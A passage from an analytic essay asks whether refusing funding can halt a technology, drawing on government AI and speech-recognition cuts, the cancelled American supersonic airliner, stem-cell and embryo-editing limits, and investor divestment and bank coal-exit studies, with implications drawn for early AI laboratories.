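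DARPA also withdrew from speech recognition. It spent $3 million a year from 1971 to 1976 on programs that could follow continuous speech. HARPY, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, came closest to the targets and may have beaten them, but DARPA and the researchers hadn't agreed in advance how to test the programs. Some of DARPA's managers thought the work had failed, and the agency dropped a planned second five years. It didn't return on a large scale until 1984. Companies filled part of the eight-year gap, including IBM, which continued its work with its own money.

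### Japan brings the money back

In 1982 Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build a new kind of computer for AI. It alarmed Britain and the United States, which feared losing their computer industries.

Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which put £350 million into computing research, including AI. The University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) describes it as still Britain's largest programme of its kind. Agar's notes show how opinion changed. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill, but in 1982 he co-wrote a review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of the staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

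Japan spent around $400 million on its Fifth Generation computing project and got very little commercial value from it. Its rivals reacted when the project was announced, long before anyone knew whether it would work. The United States started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. A government that refuses to fund a technology because it looks useless can evidently change its mind quickly when another country seems to want it.

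Much of the new money went into expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. In the late 1980s the boom collapsed. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, calls this the real AI winter. According to *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022), many customers found expert systems too expensive for what they did, and hundreds of AI companies went bankrupt. DARPA cut its spending on new AI projects, and Britain let Alvey end without a second phase.

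This time private investors and governments lost interest together, so there was much less money to replace what was lost. But much AI research could continue on very little. Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military money, and a small Canadian research institute helped pay his salary. He and a few others kept working on neural networks while most of the field considered them a dead end.

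### Were slow computers the real limit?

Grants may have mattered less than they seem to, because the computers of the time couldn't run much of what researchers wanted to try. In *ROBOT* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimates that the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990. Computers improved enormously in that time, but AI researchers went from sharing a few very expensive machines to having many cheap ones.

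Speech recognition is a good example. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on DARPA's programme as students, joined IBM in 1975. There they built a program that knew 1,000 words and took about an hour to decode a single sentence. If someone needs four seconds to say the sentence, the computer has to become 900 times faster to keep up:

3,600 seconds ÷ 4 seconds = 900 ≈ 2^10

That is about ten doublings of speed. At one doubling every eighteen months to two years, ten doublings take fifteen to twenty years, so computers would have been fast enough some time in the 1990s. The Bakers' own company, Dragon Systems, released its first general-purpose program for continuous speech in July 1997. The calculation leaves out two things. Better methods should have shortened the wait, and running on customers' personal computers instead of an IBM mainframe should have lengthened it. Even so, another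 five years of DARPA money could hardly have put speech recognition on people's desks in 1981.

Money and computers aren't entirely separate explanations, since bigger budgets could have bought faster machines. Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* says that AI researchers had to settle for $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. With $100,000 still available for each machine in the late 1980s, they might have had up to ten times the power. Personal computers reached that level in 1993, so the smaller budgets may have held researchers back by about five years.

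In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether Moravec meant that the typical researcher's computer sets the pace of progress. A few researchers must have had much faster machines, and if computing power drives progress, they should have pulled far ahead. Moravec points to computer chess as the main area where programs did get more power, and chess programs improved steadily until one beat the world champion in 1997. But chess has fixed rules and rewards fast searching, so it is weak evidence about language or vision.

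Neural networks needed far more computing power than any grant could have bought. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet could do about three trillion calculations a second, roughly three million times as many as a 1 MIPS machine. Lighthill was largely right that faster computers wouldn't rescue the search methods of 1973, but they did rescue neural networks, which learn from examples instead of checking every possibility.

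The cuts therefore probably delayed AI as a whole by a few years at most. Chipmakers earned their money from other customers and kept improving computers throughout, which made it easy for the field to catch up.

### The airliner that nobody rescued

The American supersonic airliner is the best example of a government refusal that lasted. In November 1962, Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde, a passenger aircraft that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The following June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would build one too. The government would pay three-quarters of the development cost, and it later agreed to raise its share to about 90% for most of that cost. Boeing won the competition to build the aircraft with a design that was much larger and faster than Concorde.

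An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people along its path hear as a loud bang. In 1964 the government tested the public's reaction by flying military jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months. About a quarter of the residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. If airlines could fly at full speed only over the sea, they would need far fewer of the aircraft. Boeing also had to abandon its original design, whose wings swung backwards in flight, because it was too heavy.

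Environmental groups campaigned against the American supersonic airliner because of its noise and the possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Economists who often disagreed with each other, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, opposed the subsidy. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. By then the government had spent nearly $1 billion, and Boeing hadn't finished a prototype.

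Two months later the House reversed its decision. But Boeing said that restarting would cost at least $500 million more than before, and the Senate refused again. Aviation enthusiasts sent almost $1 million in donations, which would have covered about 0.2% of the extra $500 million alone.

Airlines had reserved 122 of the aircraft, but none offered to pay to finish its development. Boeing couldn't afford to either. It had borrowed heavily to develop the 747, was getting few new orders, and had already cut its workforce from about 100,000 to fewer than 40,000. Any new investor would have had to pay for the prototypes and then find several billion dollars for a factory before anyone bought a seat.

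Concorde carried on, partly for legal reasons. A new British government wanted to cancel it in 1964, but the treaty had no exit clause and ministers feared that France would sue. Concorde began flying passengers in 1976. Only British Airways and Air France operated it, with fourteen aircraft between them, and they retired the last one in 2003. The Soviet Union's version carried passengers for about seven months.

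So Congress didn't stop supersonic travel, and for a while the Americans were behind. But Concorde's effect on American funders was the opposite of the Fifth Generation project's. Boeing and every big airline watched it fly for 27 years, and nearly all the airlines concluded that they had been right not to buy one. Fuel prices had risen steeply in 1973, and a supersonic aircraft burns far more fuel per passenger. NASA spent heavily on a successor in the 1990s and gave up in 1999, after Boeing lost interest.

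The lack of a cheap way to continue was just as important. By the time DARPA dropped speech recognition, the Bakers had moved to IBM, where they could carry on with the company's money and computers, whereas an engineer who left Boeing in 1971 couldn't attract investors by building a small part of an airliner. A coal-fired power station also needs a lot of money at once, but banks have much more reason to lend because it can sell electricity as soon as it opens.

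In 1973 the United States banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. The ban can't explain why Congress voted against funding in 1971, but it discouraged later investors. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. By then a private company, Boom Supersonic, had flown a small test aircraft faster than sound. More than fifty years after the vote in Congress, the company is still a long way from carrying passengers.

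Congress might have achieved less than this suggests. If it had kept paying, Boeing would probably have built two prototypes and then failed to sell many aircraft, as Concorde's makers did. The refusal lasted largely because few customers wanted the aircraft at that price.

### Stem cells find other backers

Human embryonic stem cells had much better prospects and cost far less to study. They come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to replace damaged tissue. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998, using money from Geron, a biotechnology company. Congress had already banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos.

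President Clinton's officials found a way to fund research on embryonic stem cells and invited scientists to apply, but George W. Bush took office before they made any grants. In August 2001 Bush announced a compromise. The government would pay for research on existing cell lines, which are colonies of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory, but not for creating or studying new ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* puts the number of eligible lines at 21. Most of the existing lines contained traces of mouse cells, which made them unsuitable for treating people.

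Bush refused on moral grounds to encourage the destruction of more embryos, but he left companies, charities and the states free to fund whatever they liked. Because the federal government withheld money without banning the research, the policy is an unusually good test of a funding refusal.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what happened next by comparing stem cell research with research on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields began with American breakthroughs in 1998 and became popular at the same time, but the government put no special limits on RNA interference. They needed this comparison because other countries were gaining on the United States in most sciences anyway, so counting American papers before and after 2001 would not have isolated the effect of the limits on stem cell research.

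They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. For each paper, they counted how many later papers cited it every year, and whether the authors of those later papers worked in the United States. Suppose that American citations had fallen from 100% to 60% of foreign ones for stem cells, and from 100% to 90% for RNA interference. The policy's estimated effect would then be 0.60 ÷ 0.90 = 0.67, a fall of a third. Economists call this a difference-in-differences method. Their actual results were larger at first and then shrank:

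| Period | American stem-cell research, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the gap was too small to tell apart from zero. If we count every year's expected output equally, the shortfalls add up to almost three years of American research lost over seven years:

0.51 + (2 × 0.59) + (4 × 0.29) = 2.85

The worldwide loss is harder to estimate. Before 2001, American and foreign scientists were producing about the same number of these papers. If foreign scientists continued at the expected rate, the world total in 2002 and 2003 was about 30% lower than expected. If they sped up because the Americans had slowed down, the world lost less, and part of the apparent American decline is really a foreign increase.

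It is also unclear how much of the fall was due to the funding limits. The fall began in 2001, but most papers published that year must have come from work begun before Bush's announcement. Furman and colleagues think that uncertainty after the 2000 election may have discouraged scientists. When they used other kinds of stem-cell research for comparison, they found a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. They trust that comparison less, because a scientist who couldn't get money for human embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse cells.

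The recovery depended a lot on where scientists worked and who they worked with. Those at the 25 leading American universities were almost back to normal after 2003, while others recovered more slowly and less fully. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, and donors had given it about $50 million by 2006. It had to keep this work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for, and some professors ran two laboratories. Americans who worked with foreign colleagues did better than those who worked only with other Americans.

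State governments later funded stem-cell research too. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for it over ten years, an average of $300 million a year. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005. California's money also covered other stem cells, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the state alone promised far more than the federal government was spending. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that Bush's limits increased total funding by provoking states, companies and charities to give.

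This is quite plausible for the total over ten years, but the new money arrived slowly. In December 2005, New Jersey became the first state to fund research projects, and even in 2007 the states had paid out only a small part of what they had approved. The recovery had begun in 2004, so private donors and foreign partners must have accounted for most of it at first.

*The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* compared California with a "synthetic" California, a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before 2004. California produced 20% more stem-cell papers than the synthetic version, with little change in their average quality. That is a modest return on $3 billion, and it suggests that some of the money went to research that someone else would have funded.

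President Obama lifted the limits in 2009. By then, scientists had learned to turn adult cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, which meant that many researchers no longer needed embryos. Bush's limits had held American researchers back badly for about three years, and some of them for six. They had much less effect on the technology, because a laboratory could keep running on a few million dollars and many people wanted cures.

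### Editing embryos: money and law

Scientists who want to change the genes of human embryos face both a lack of public money and legal bans. Such changes can pass to the child's descendants. In April 2015, Chinese researchers reported the first experiments, on embryos that couldn't have developed into babies. Within days, the head of the US National Institutes of Health said the agency wouldn't fund any such work.

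The American government refused to fund gene editing in human embryos, but other funders soon paid for it. In 2017 a team led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov in Oregon reported that it had corrected, in dozens of embryos, a gene mutation that causes heart disease. The money came from his university, American charities and a South Korean research institute. The government's refusal delayed the first big American experiment by about two years at most, and possibly not at all.

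Since late 2015 Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from spending money to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without the FDA's consent, so this budget rule is very close to a legal ban. A rich donor can't get around it by paying for the trial, as they could with a missing research grant.

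In Britain, by contrast, the regulator has licensed scientists to edit embryos for research since 2016, and public money supports some of the work, but the law forbids placing an edited embryo in a woman's womb. Neither country has reported the birth of a gene-edited child. The known births were in China, where the scientist He Jiankui announced twins in 2018. Chinese investigators said he had raised the money himself. A court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made the procedure a specific crime.

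The absence of births from edited embryos in Britain and America doesn't prove that the laws prevented them. The technique is still dangerous. Researchers at Columbia University found in 2020 that the cut meant to repair a gene often caused an embryo to lose a whole chromosome or a large part of one. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can also have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few need editing.

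Mitochondrial replacement gives a clearer comparison, because doctors already know how to do it. It uses a donor's egg to avoid faults in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and carry a few genes of their own. Britain legalised it in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. The American budget rule stops clinics there from offering it. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, avoided the rule by transferring an embryo in Mexico, but he couldn't offer the treatment at home, however much his patients were willing to pay. The law didn't prevent every case, but it had a much larger effect than the lack of grants.

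Private investors became more interested in embryo editing in 2025. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio were set up with similar aims. That May, three scientific and industry groups had called for a ten-year worldwide ban on using edited embryos for pregnancies.

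Thirty million dollars is small compared with the cost of an airliner, but it is more than the federal government spent on all human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005. Preventive says it will do only laboratory research until it can show that editing is safe. If it succeeds, it will still need a country that allows the births, and it has reportedly looked at the United Arab Emirates. Funders who want to stop a technology before it reaches this stage have to act while few people can do the work. Some now hope to do this with mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

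## What happens when banks and shareholders refuse a whole industry?

A government that cancels a research programme is often its only funder. A coal company is less vulnerable to losing a funder because it has thousands of shareholders, a dozen or more banks and customers who pay it every day. Campaigners have still spent decades asking investors to divest from coal, tobacco, weapons and apartheid South Africa, so economists have had many cases to study. Divestment means selling, or declining to hold, the shares or debt of companies one objects to.

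### How selling shares could hurt a company

When a pension fund sells its shares in a coal company because of pollution, another investor buys them, and the company's bank balance stays the same. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, point out that the sale can therefore affect the company only indirectly. The new owner might vote differently, but she probably cares less about pollution than the fund did.

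A fund that sells its shares can affect the company only through the share price. To find a buyer, the fund has to accept a lower price, and a buyer who pays less for the same future profits earns a higher return. The return that investors demand to finance a company is its cost of capital. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that when the cost of capital rises, fewer projects are worth building and the company grows more slowly.

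Suppose a power station costs $1 billion to build and will then earn $110 million a year for twenty years. That adds up to $2.2 billion, but investors could earn a return elsewhere while they wait, so later income is worth less to them. If r is the cost of capital, the power station's value today, in millions of dollars, is:

value = 110 × (1 − (1 + r)^−20) ÷ r

At a cost of capital of 8%, the power station is worth $1.08 billion and the company builds it. At 10%, it is worth about $940 million, less than it costs to build, so the company abandons it. The break-even rate is just over 9%. A power station earning $150 million a year would be worth building at either rate, so a higher cost of capital stops only projects that were barely worth building at the lower rate.

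A young private company has no listed shares for investors to sell, so an investor who refuses it withholds cash directly, which is a point in favour of early refusal. But a higher cost of capital is much less likely to end the project. Suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of being worth $3 billion in ten years, and will otherwise be worth nothing. An investor who wants an average return of 30% a year would value it at about $22 million today, and one who wants 32% would value it at about $19 million. To raise $5 million, the founder would have to sell 23% of the company to the first investor or 27% to the second, a difference that would annoy her but hardly make her give up.

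### How many investors would have to refuse?

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models how divestment could push companies to change. In the model, green investors won't hold polluters' shares, so the other investors have to hold more of them and bear more of the risk. Each remaining investor has to hold 25% more if a fifth of investors leave, and twice as much if half leave. They accept the extra risk only at a lower share price, and a polluter will clean up once doing so would raise the value of its shares by more than the cost of reform.

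*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* concludes that, with realistic numbers, more than 20% of investors would have to be green before any polluter reformed. Green investors held at most 10% of funds at the time.

Berk and van Binsbergen think the effect is far smaller. They show that it depends mainly on three things: the share of wealth that refuses (s), the refused companies' share of the stock market (d), and how closely those companies' returns move with everyone else's (the correlation, ρ). If investors care only about risk and average return, and the two groups of shares are about equally volatile, the result is roughly:

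rise in cost of capital ≈ m × d × (1 − ρ²) × s ÷ (1 − s)

Here m is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe government bonds. The last part of the formula, s ÷ (1 − s), is the extra amount each remaining investor has to hold. The correlation, ρ, matters because investors can easily swap one group of shares for another that behaves in almost the same way. If the two groups moved in perfect step (ρ = 1), the remaining investors would face no extra risk and divestment would not affect the price.

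According to Berk and van Binsbergen, socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of American stock market wealth, the companies they avoid make up about a quarter of the market, and the correlation is very high. They estimate that divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. Taking 6% for m and 0.925 for ρ, the formula gives the same answer, and it also shows what a wider refusal would do:

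| Share of wealth that refuses | Extra shares each remaining investor must hold | Cost of capital, starting from 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8.004% |
| 20% | 25% | 8.05% |
| 50% | 100% | 8.22% |
| 80% | 400% | 8.87% |

The present level of divestment would reduce the value of the $1.08 billion power station by about $350,000. The company would still build it if 80% of investors refused to invest, but not if about 83% did. This fits Berk and van Binsbergen's own conclusion that socially responsible investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

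The two models give different results partly because they were built to answer different questions. Heinkel and colleagues asked when the first polluter would find it worthwhile to clean up, which takes little pressure from investors if the reform is cheap. Berk and van Binsbergen asked when investors could change a company's investment plans in general.

They also checked their result against share prices. The largest social index fund follows an index that adds or drops companies because of their social records. When it did so, the companies' share prices hardly moved. This is reasonable evidence that refusal by a small group of investors has little effect, but it can't show what would happen if half the market refused, because that has never happened.

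Other researchers have found much larger differences in returns. Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites a 2019 study, *The Contributions of Betas versus Characteristics to the ESG Premium*, which compared companies by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. Companies that scored one standard deviation lower had expected returns 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. A difference that large would be enough to stop the power station.

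But companies with low scores may have to pay more for other reasons, such as the risk of lawsuits or new regulations. *Social Screens and Systematic Boycott Risk* (Luo and Balvers, 2014) attributes the unusually high returns on "sin" stocks such as tobacco to investors' boycotts, and argues that litigation risk, neglect by investors and difficulty in trading the shares can't readily explain them. Even so, a refusal by a few percent of investors seems unlikely to account for a gap hundreds of times larger than the formula predicts, because other investors could easily profit by closing it.

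Companies act on what their managers believe capital costs, so divestment could change their plans if managers overestimate its effect, even if Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate is correct. *Climate Capitalists* gathers these beliefs from companies' conference calls with investors. Until 2016, companies with greener and browner investments thought they faced about the same cost of capital. These perceived costs then diverged as money poured into sustainable funds.

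Investors also influence one another. In the computer model in *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (2019), investors who see others divest may come to expect strict climate policies, which would make fossil fuel companies worth less. The price of these companies can then collapse even if fewer than 15% of investors divest, but only if investors exchange opinions more often than they trade. Nobody has seen this happen to a real industry.

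None of these estimates applies directly to a start-up. The formula assumes that everyone can buy a small piece of every company, whereas an early research company sells large pieces to a few people. Four out of five potential investors may well refuse, but the fifth can take their shares if she has enough money and a reason to believe in the company, even without a slightly lower price.

### South Africa: shares and loans

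The campaign against apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation, was the most famous divestment campaign of the twentieth century. By the late 1980s, many American universities, cities and pension funds had sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa.

In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), Teoh, Welch and Wazzan tested whether the boycott of South Africa hurt the companies that did business there. They used an event study, which compared share price movements with those expected from the rest of the market when Congress took steps towards sanctions, when pension funds announced that they were selling, and when companies announced that they were leaving South Africa. They found little visible effect on the companies, on the banks that lent to South Africa, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

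Any effect would have been hard to detect. Most of the American companies earned only a tiny part of their profits in South Africa, so even a campaign that ruined their business there would barely have moved their share prices. Investors may also have expected many of the announcements. The study doesn't rule out political effects either. The campaign kept apartheid in the news, and in 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to impose sanctions.

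Lenders had a much larger effect. In July 1985, soon after the South African government declared a state of emergency, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks did the same. Within weeks the government closed the stock exchange for several days and suspended repayments on roughly $14 billion of foreign debt.

Chase refused mainly because it feared it wouldn't get its money back, not on grounds of conscience. Its refusal worked quickly because so many of the loans were due at once. Still, the contrast with the share sales is striking, since in both cases foreigners were withdrawing from the same country in the same decade.

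### Banks that stopped lending to coal companies

Coal gives a better test of refusing to lend, because many banks publicly refused to finance it, at different times. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found 82 banks that published policies against financing coal between 2014 and 2021. Banks with such policies had previously supplied about 60% of the industry's debt.

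The policies varied widely. In 2020 the Japanese bank MUFG stopped financing new coal power stations and mountaintop-removal coal mining, but little else. The British bank Barclays stopped financing new coal mines and power stations in 2019, and in 2020 it began dropping companies that got most of their revenue from coal, with stricter limits to follow in 2025 and 2030. Green and Vallee listed a range of possible coal deals and scored each policy by the share it would forbid. At their strictest, MUFG's policy scores 0.14 and Barclays' scores 0.93.

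To separate the effect of banks' coal policies from any fall in coal companies' own demand for loans, Green and Vallee looked at which banks each company had used between 2009 and 2013, before any of the policies existed. A company that got 80% of its loans from Barclays and the rest from a bank with no policy would eventually have an exposure of 0.8 × 0.93 = 0.74. With MUFG in place of Barclays, its exposure would be only 0.11. Economists call this way of measuring exposure a shift-share design. Green and Vallee then compared companies in the same country and year, so that a national carbon tax or cheap gas wouldn't distort the result.

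They report that a company with one standard deviation more exposure issued 20% less debt a year. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because its size depends on whether one counts in dollars or in millions of dollars. This is because they added one to every amount before taking logarithms, in order to include years in which a company didn't borrow. In their simpler result, the same exposure lowered a company's chance of borrowing in a given year by 3.2 percentage points, or 5.6% of the usual rate. When companies did borrow, the amount didn't clearly change.

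The coal companies didn't seem to replace the lost loans. Those that relied more on banks with coal policies didn't borrow more from new banks or sell more shares, and their long-term debt and total assets shrank. Their existing banks without coal policies may have funded a larger part of each loan, but the data often don't show how much each bank lent.

Green and Vallee also followed about 4,100 power-generating units. Before 2015, an owner's exposure didn't predict whether its units would close. After 2015, a unit whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41% more likely to close in a given year. If 2 in 100 units would normally close in a year, nearly 3 in 100 would close at that higher exposure. The effect was strongest for small owners.

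An earlier version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that banks' coal exit policies had prevented a gigaton (a billion tonnes) of greenhouse gas emissions from coal power between 2015 and 2021, but warned that this ignored emissions from whatever replaced the coal. The published version gives 0.62 gigatons from energy production, roughly 1% of what the world's coal power stations emitted in those years.

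This is the best evidence that private financiers can shrink an industry by refusing to fund it, but it has weaknesses. Five banks account for 88% of the weight in the main result, so something unusual about their customers could produce much of the effect. The lending data also end in 2021, just before coal prices reached record highs and let many companies pay for projects out of profits.

The history of the Australian miner Whitehaven Coal suggests that other lenders could eventually step in. In 2023 its finance chief, Kevin Ball, said it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding". Less than a year later, Whitehaven bought two large mines from BHP with the help of a $1.1 billion loan at a high interest rate. Much of the loan came from private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system.

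Other refusals by banks have had little or no effect. *Can Banks Save Mountains?* reports no meaningful change in average lending or mining under earlier bank policies against mountaintop removal, although large banks and those under pressure from the media did cut back more. Sachdeva and colleagues (2023), whom Green and Vallee cite, studied Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain customers, and found that those customers replaced all of the lost credit. Green and Vallee think they could do so because only a few banks had withdrawn, whereas most of the big lenders to coal had stopped lending to it.

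The banks may not keep refusing. Jamet and Bousquet studied 111 banks in 31 countries and found that the banks had only partial coal policies and still lent a lot to coal companies. They also found that how strict a bank's policy was depended heavily on its government's energy and climate policies, so a bank may relax its policy when the government changes. It would also have a small financial reason to do so. Fatmy, de Moraes and colleagues (2026) found that among the 60 largest banks, those that financed more fossil fuels earned slightly higher profits, though the stock market valued them slightly less.

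### When three governments stopped paying for coal plants abroad

Japan, South Korea and China were by far the largest public funders of coal power stations in other countries, mostly in Asia. In 2021, all three promised to stop. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, announced his country's promise in April, Japan made a similar one with the other G7 countries by June, and in September Xi Jinping told the United Nations that China would build no new coal power projects abroad.

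Some projects lost their funding as a direct result. In 2022 Japan withdrew its support from a second power station at Matarbari in Bangladesh and another at Indramayu in Indonesia, and neither went ahead. The two countries couldn't easily replace loans of more than a billion dollars, repaid over several decades, particularly when the other two likely lenders had also withdrawn.

But the promises didn't cover deals that the banks had already signed, so the Vung Ang 2 coal plant in Vietnam went ahead with Japanese and Korean money. Chinese companies also kept building coal power stations in Indonesia to run nickel and aluminium smelters, because they could treat these stations as part of a factory instead of as power projects.

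Nobody has isolated the effect of these promises as carefully as Green and Vallee did for the banks. Chinese lending for coal abroad had already fallen sharply before Xi spoke. Bangladesh cancelled ten planned coal power stations in the summer of 2021, when Japan was still willing to pay for Matarbari and China had promised nothing. Solar power was getting cheaper, and the pandemic had left many governments short of money. The refusals probably ended some projects that were already struggling.

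Refusals by banks and shareholders did not stop countries that could finance their own coal plants. According to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air and Global Energy Monitor, China began building about 95 gigawatts of coal power at home in 2024, the most in almost a decade. India's state-owned lenders also continued to finance new coal power stations.

An AI laboratory in 2010 couldn't fund itself, so it was more like Bangladesh than China. But it needed only about two million dollars, which one rich person could supply.

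### Why loans are harder to replace than shareholders

A shareholder in a listed company can sell within seconds to a buyer who needs to know very little about it, but a bank spends months studying a borrower's accounts, contracts and managers before making a large loan. If the bank leaves, the next one has to repeat that work, and may wonder what the first one learned. Few banks can lend on this scale, and loans for power stations often depend on local knowledge. Green and Vallee chose to study coal partly for these reasons.

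Loans also come due, so a company that borrows for five years to build something that lasts forty has to borrow again several times, and lenders can refuse each time. Shares never have to be repaid, so a company that has sold them has little reason to care who owns them next, although a low share price makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares or buy a rival.

New projects are the easiest to stop, because the money hasn't been spent yet. Once a power station exists, its owner will run it as long as the electricity sells for more than the cost of fuel and wages, even if building it was a mistake.

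Berk and van Binsbergen, however, think that refusing to fund a profitable new project makes little difference because many other investors will fund it, and that socially conscious investors do more good by funding useful projects that would otherwise lose money. Their argument is convincing for large, open markets, but the coal results and the American energy grants suggest that it is overstated where there are few lenders and information is hard to get.

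Founders Fund's retreat from DeepMind in 2013 hurt the company for much the same reasons that a bank's retreat hurts a mine. A young AI company also had few possible backers and had to keep going back to them for money.

The coal evidence probably overstates what a similar proportion of refusals would have done to an early AI laboratory, because a replacement funder can earn far more from early shares than from a loan. A bank that lends to an unpopular coal company gets its money back with interest at best, and charging a very high rate makes the borrower more likely to go bankrupt. An early shareholder can make a hundred times her money. Cutting off funding is much easier when an industry can offer its last willing lender only 12% than when it can offer its last willing investor a small chance of billions.

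### Is it better to stay and vote?

Shareholders who dislike what a company does can also keep their shares and try to change its behavior. Economists call this voice, and they call selling exit. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two in a model where companies can pay to avoid harming other people and some investors care about the harm.

Suppose a company could spend $10 million to prevent $30 million of damage to its neighbours, and each of its 1,000 equal shareholders would lose $10,000. A shareholder's vote matters only if it is decisive, so she should vote as if she were choosing for the whole company. If she cares about a dollar of other people's money only a hundredth as much as about her own, the overall gain of $20 million is worth $200,000 to her, far more than the $10,000 she would lose, so she votes to spend the money. The company will therefore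 prevent the damage if a majority of its shareholders are slightly generous in this way.

Selling shares accomplishes much less than voting them, because somebody else buys them. In the model, selling, or "exit", achieves the best result for society only if everybody cares a good deal about the harm. But if most investors are purely selfish, those who care lose every vote, so exit is more effective. In an earlier version of the paper, Broccardo and colleagues add that an individual's reasons for joining an exit don't match society's interests, so exit can even turn out worse than if everyone had been selfish.

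Real shareholders' votes are often less powerful than this. In 2021 the small investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board because much larger funds voted with it. But Exxon later bought another big oil producer and pumped more oil.

Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2026) found that American companies cut their carbon emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds owned more of them. The funds didn't seem to make more shareholder proposals or vote against directors more often, so shareholders may not need to vote to influence a company. Kahn and colleagues think managers may try to do what their owners would like. If so, a pension fund that sells its oil shares may cause more pollution than one that keeps them.

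Not everyone finds such an effect. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2022) studied socially responsible investment funds, including what happened when these funds unexpectedly received more money. The funds picked companies that were already cleaner and treated their staff better, but did not significantly change how those companies behaved. The results may differ because managers pay more attention to a huge pension fund that will hold their shares for decades than to a small fund that holds them briefly. It is too early to treat the newer result as settled.

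Outside investors in a young private company may lose every vote even if they all agree, because the founders usually control it. Jaan Tallinn found that owning shares gave him little influence over the laboratories he had backed. An investor has the most influence before she invests, when the founders still need her money and she can ask for a board seat, a veto or a particular corporate structure. But if the founders can easily get the money elsewhere, her threat to walk away gives her little power to stop the company or shape it.

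### Can refusing make a company worse?

In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found that "brown" companies (heavy polluters) polluted more when their cost of capital rose. Investors who refuse to fund these companies assume the opposite will happen. When capital became cheaper for "green" companies, their environmental impact hardly changed.

A likely reason is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later, if at all. A steelmaker that is short of cash will probably put off replacing an old furnace and run it harder. A green company such as an insurer has almost no pollution to cut, even if it can borrow cheaply.

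Refusing to invest in brown companies can do a lot of harm because they emit so much more than green ones. Hartzmark and Shue calculate that a 1% change in a typical brown company's emissions matters much more than a 100% change in a green company's. Suppose a steelmaker emits a million tonnes a year and an insurer emits 5,000. If investors move their money from the steelmaker to the insurer, and the steelmaker's emissions rise by 1% as a result, the extra 10,000 tonnes are twice what the insurer could save by eliminating its emissions. Funds also tend to exclude a brown company even after it has made a small but difficult improvement, so they don't reward it for the effort.

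This seems to contradict Green and Vallee, who found that coal companies' emissions fell when their banks withdrew. Both results can be right, because companies can respond in different ways. There is no clean version of an old coal power station, so an owner who can't borrow may as well close it. A steelmaker or an airline can carry on with dirty equipment for years. Refusing to lend at all may also have a different effect from only charging more for loans.

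An AI company is probably more like the steelmaker than the power station, because it can respond to a shortage of money in many ways other than closing. A company running out of cash has a reason to release products sooner, to accept a backer who wants them quickly, and to do less testing for dangerous behaviour, which costs money and delays sales. Nobody has measured this in AI companies as Hartzmark and Shue did for polluters. But a refusal that leaves a laboratory short of money without closing it could make its work more dangerous, even if it also slows the work down.

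## Can funders agree to refuse together?

Coal companies struggled to replace their loans because most of their big lenders left within a few years of each other, though each bank wrote its own policy. Funders could also refuse by agreement. The best current example concerns mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has made yet.

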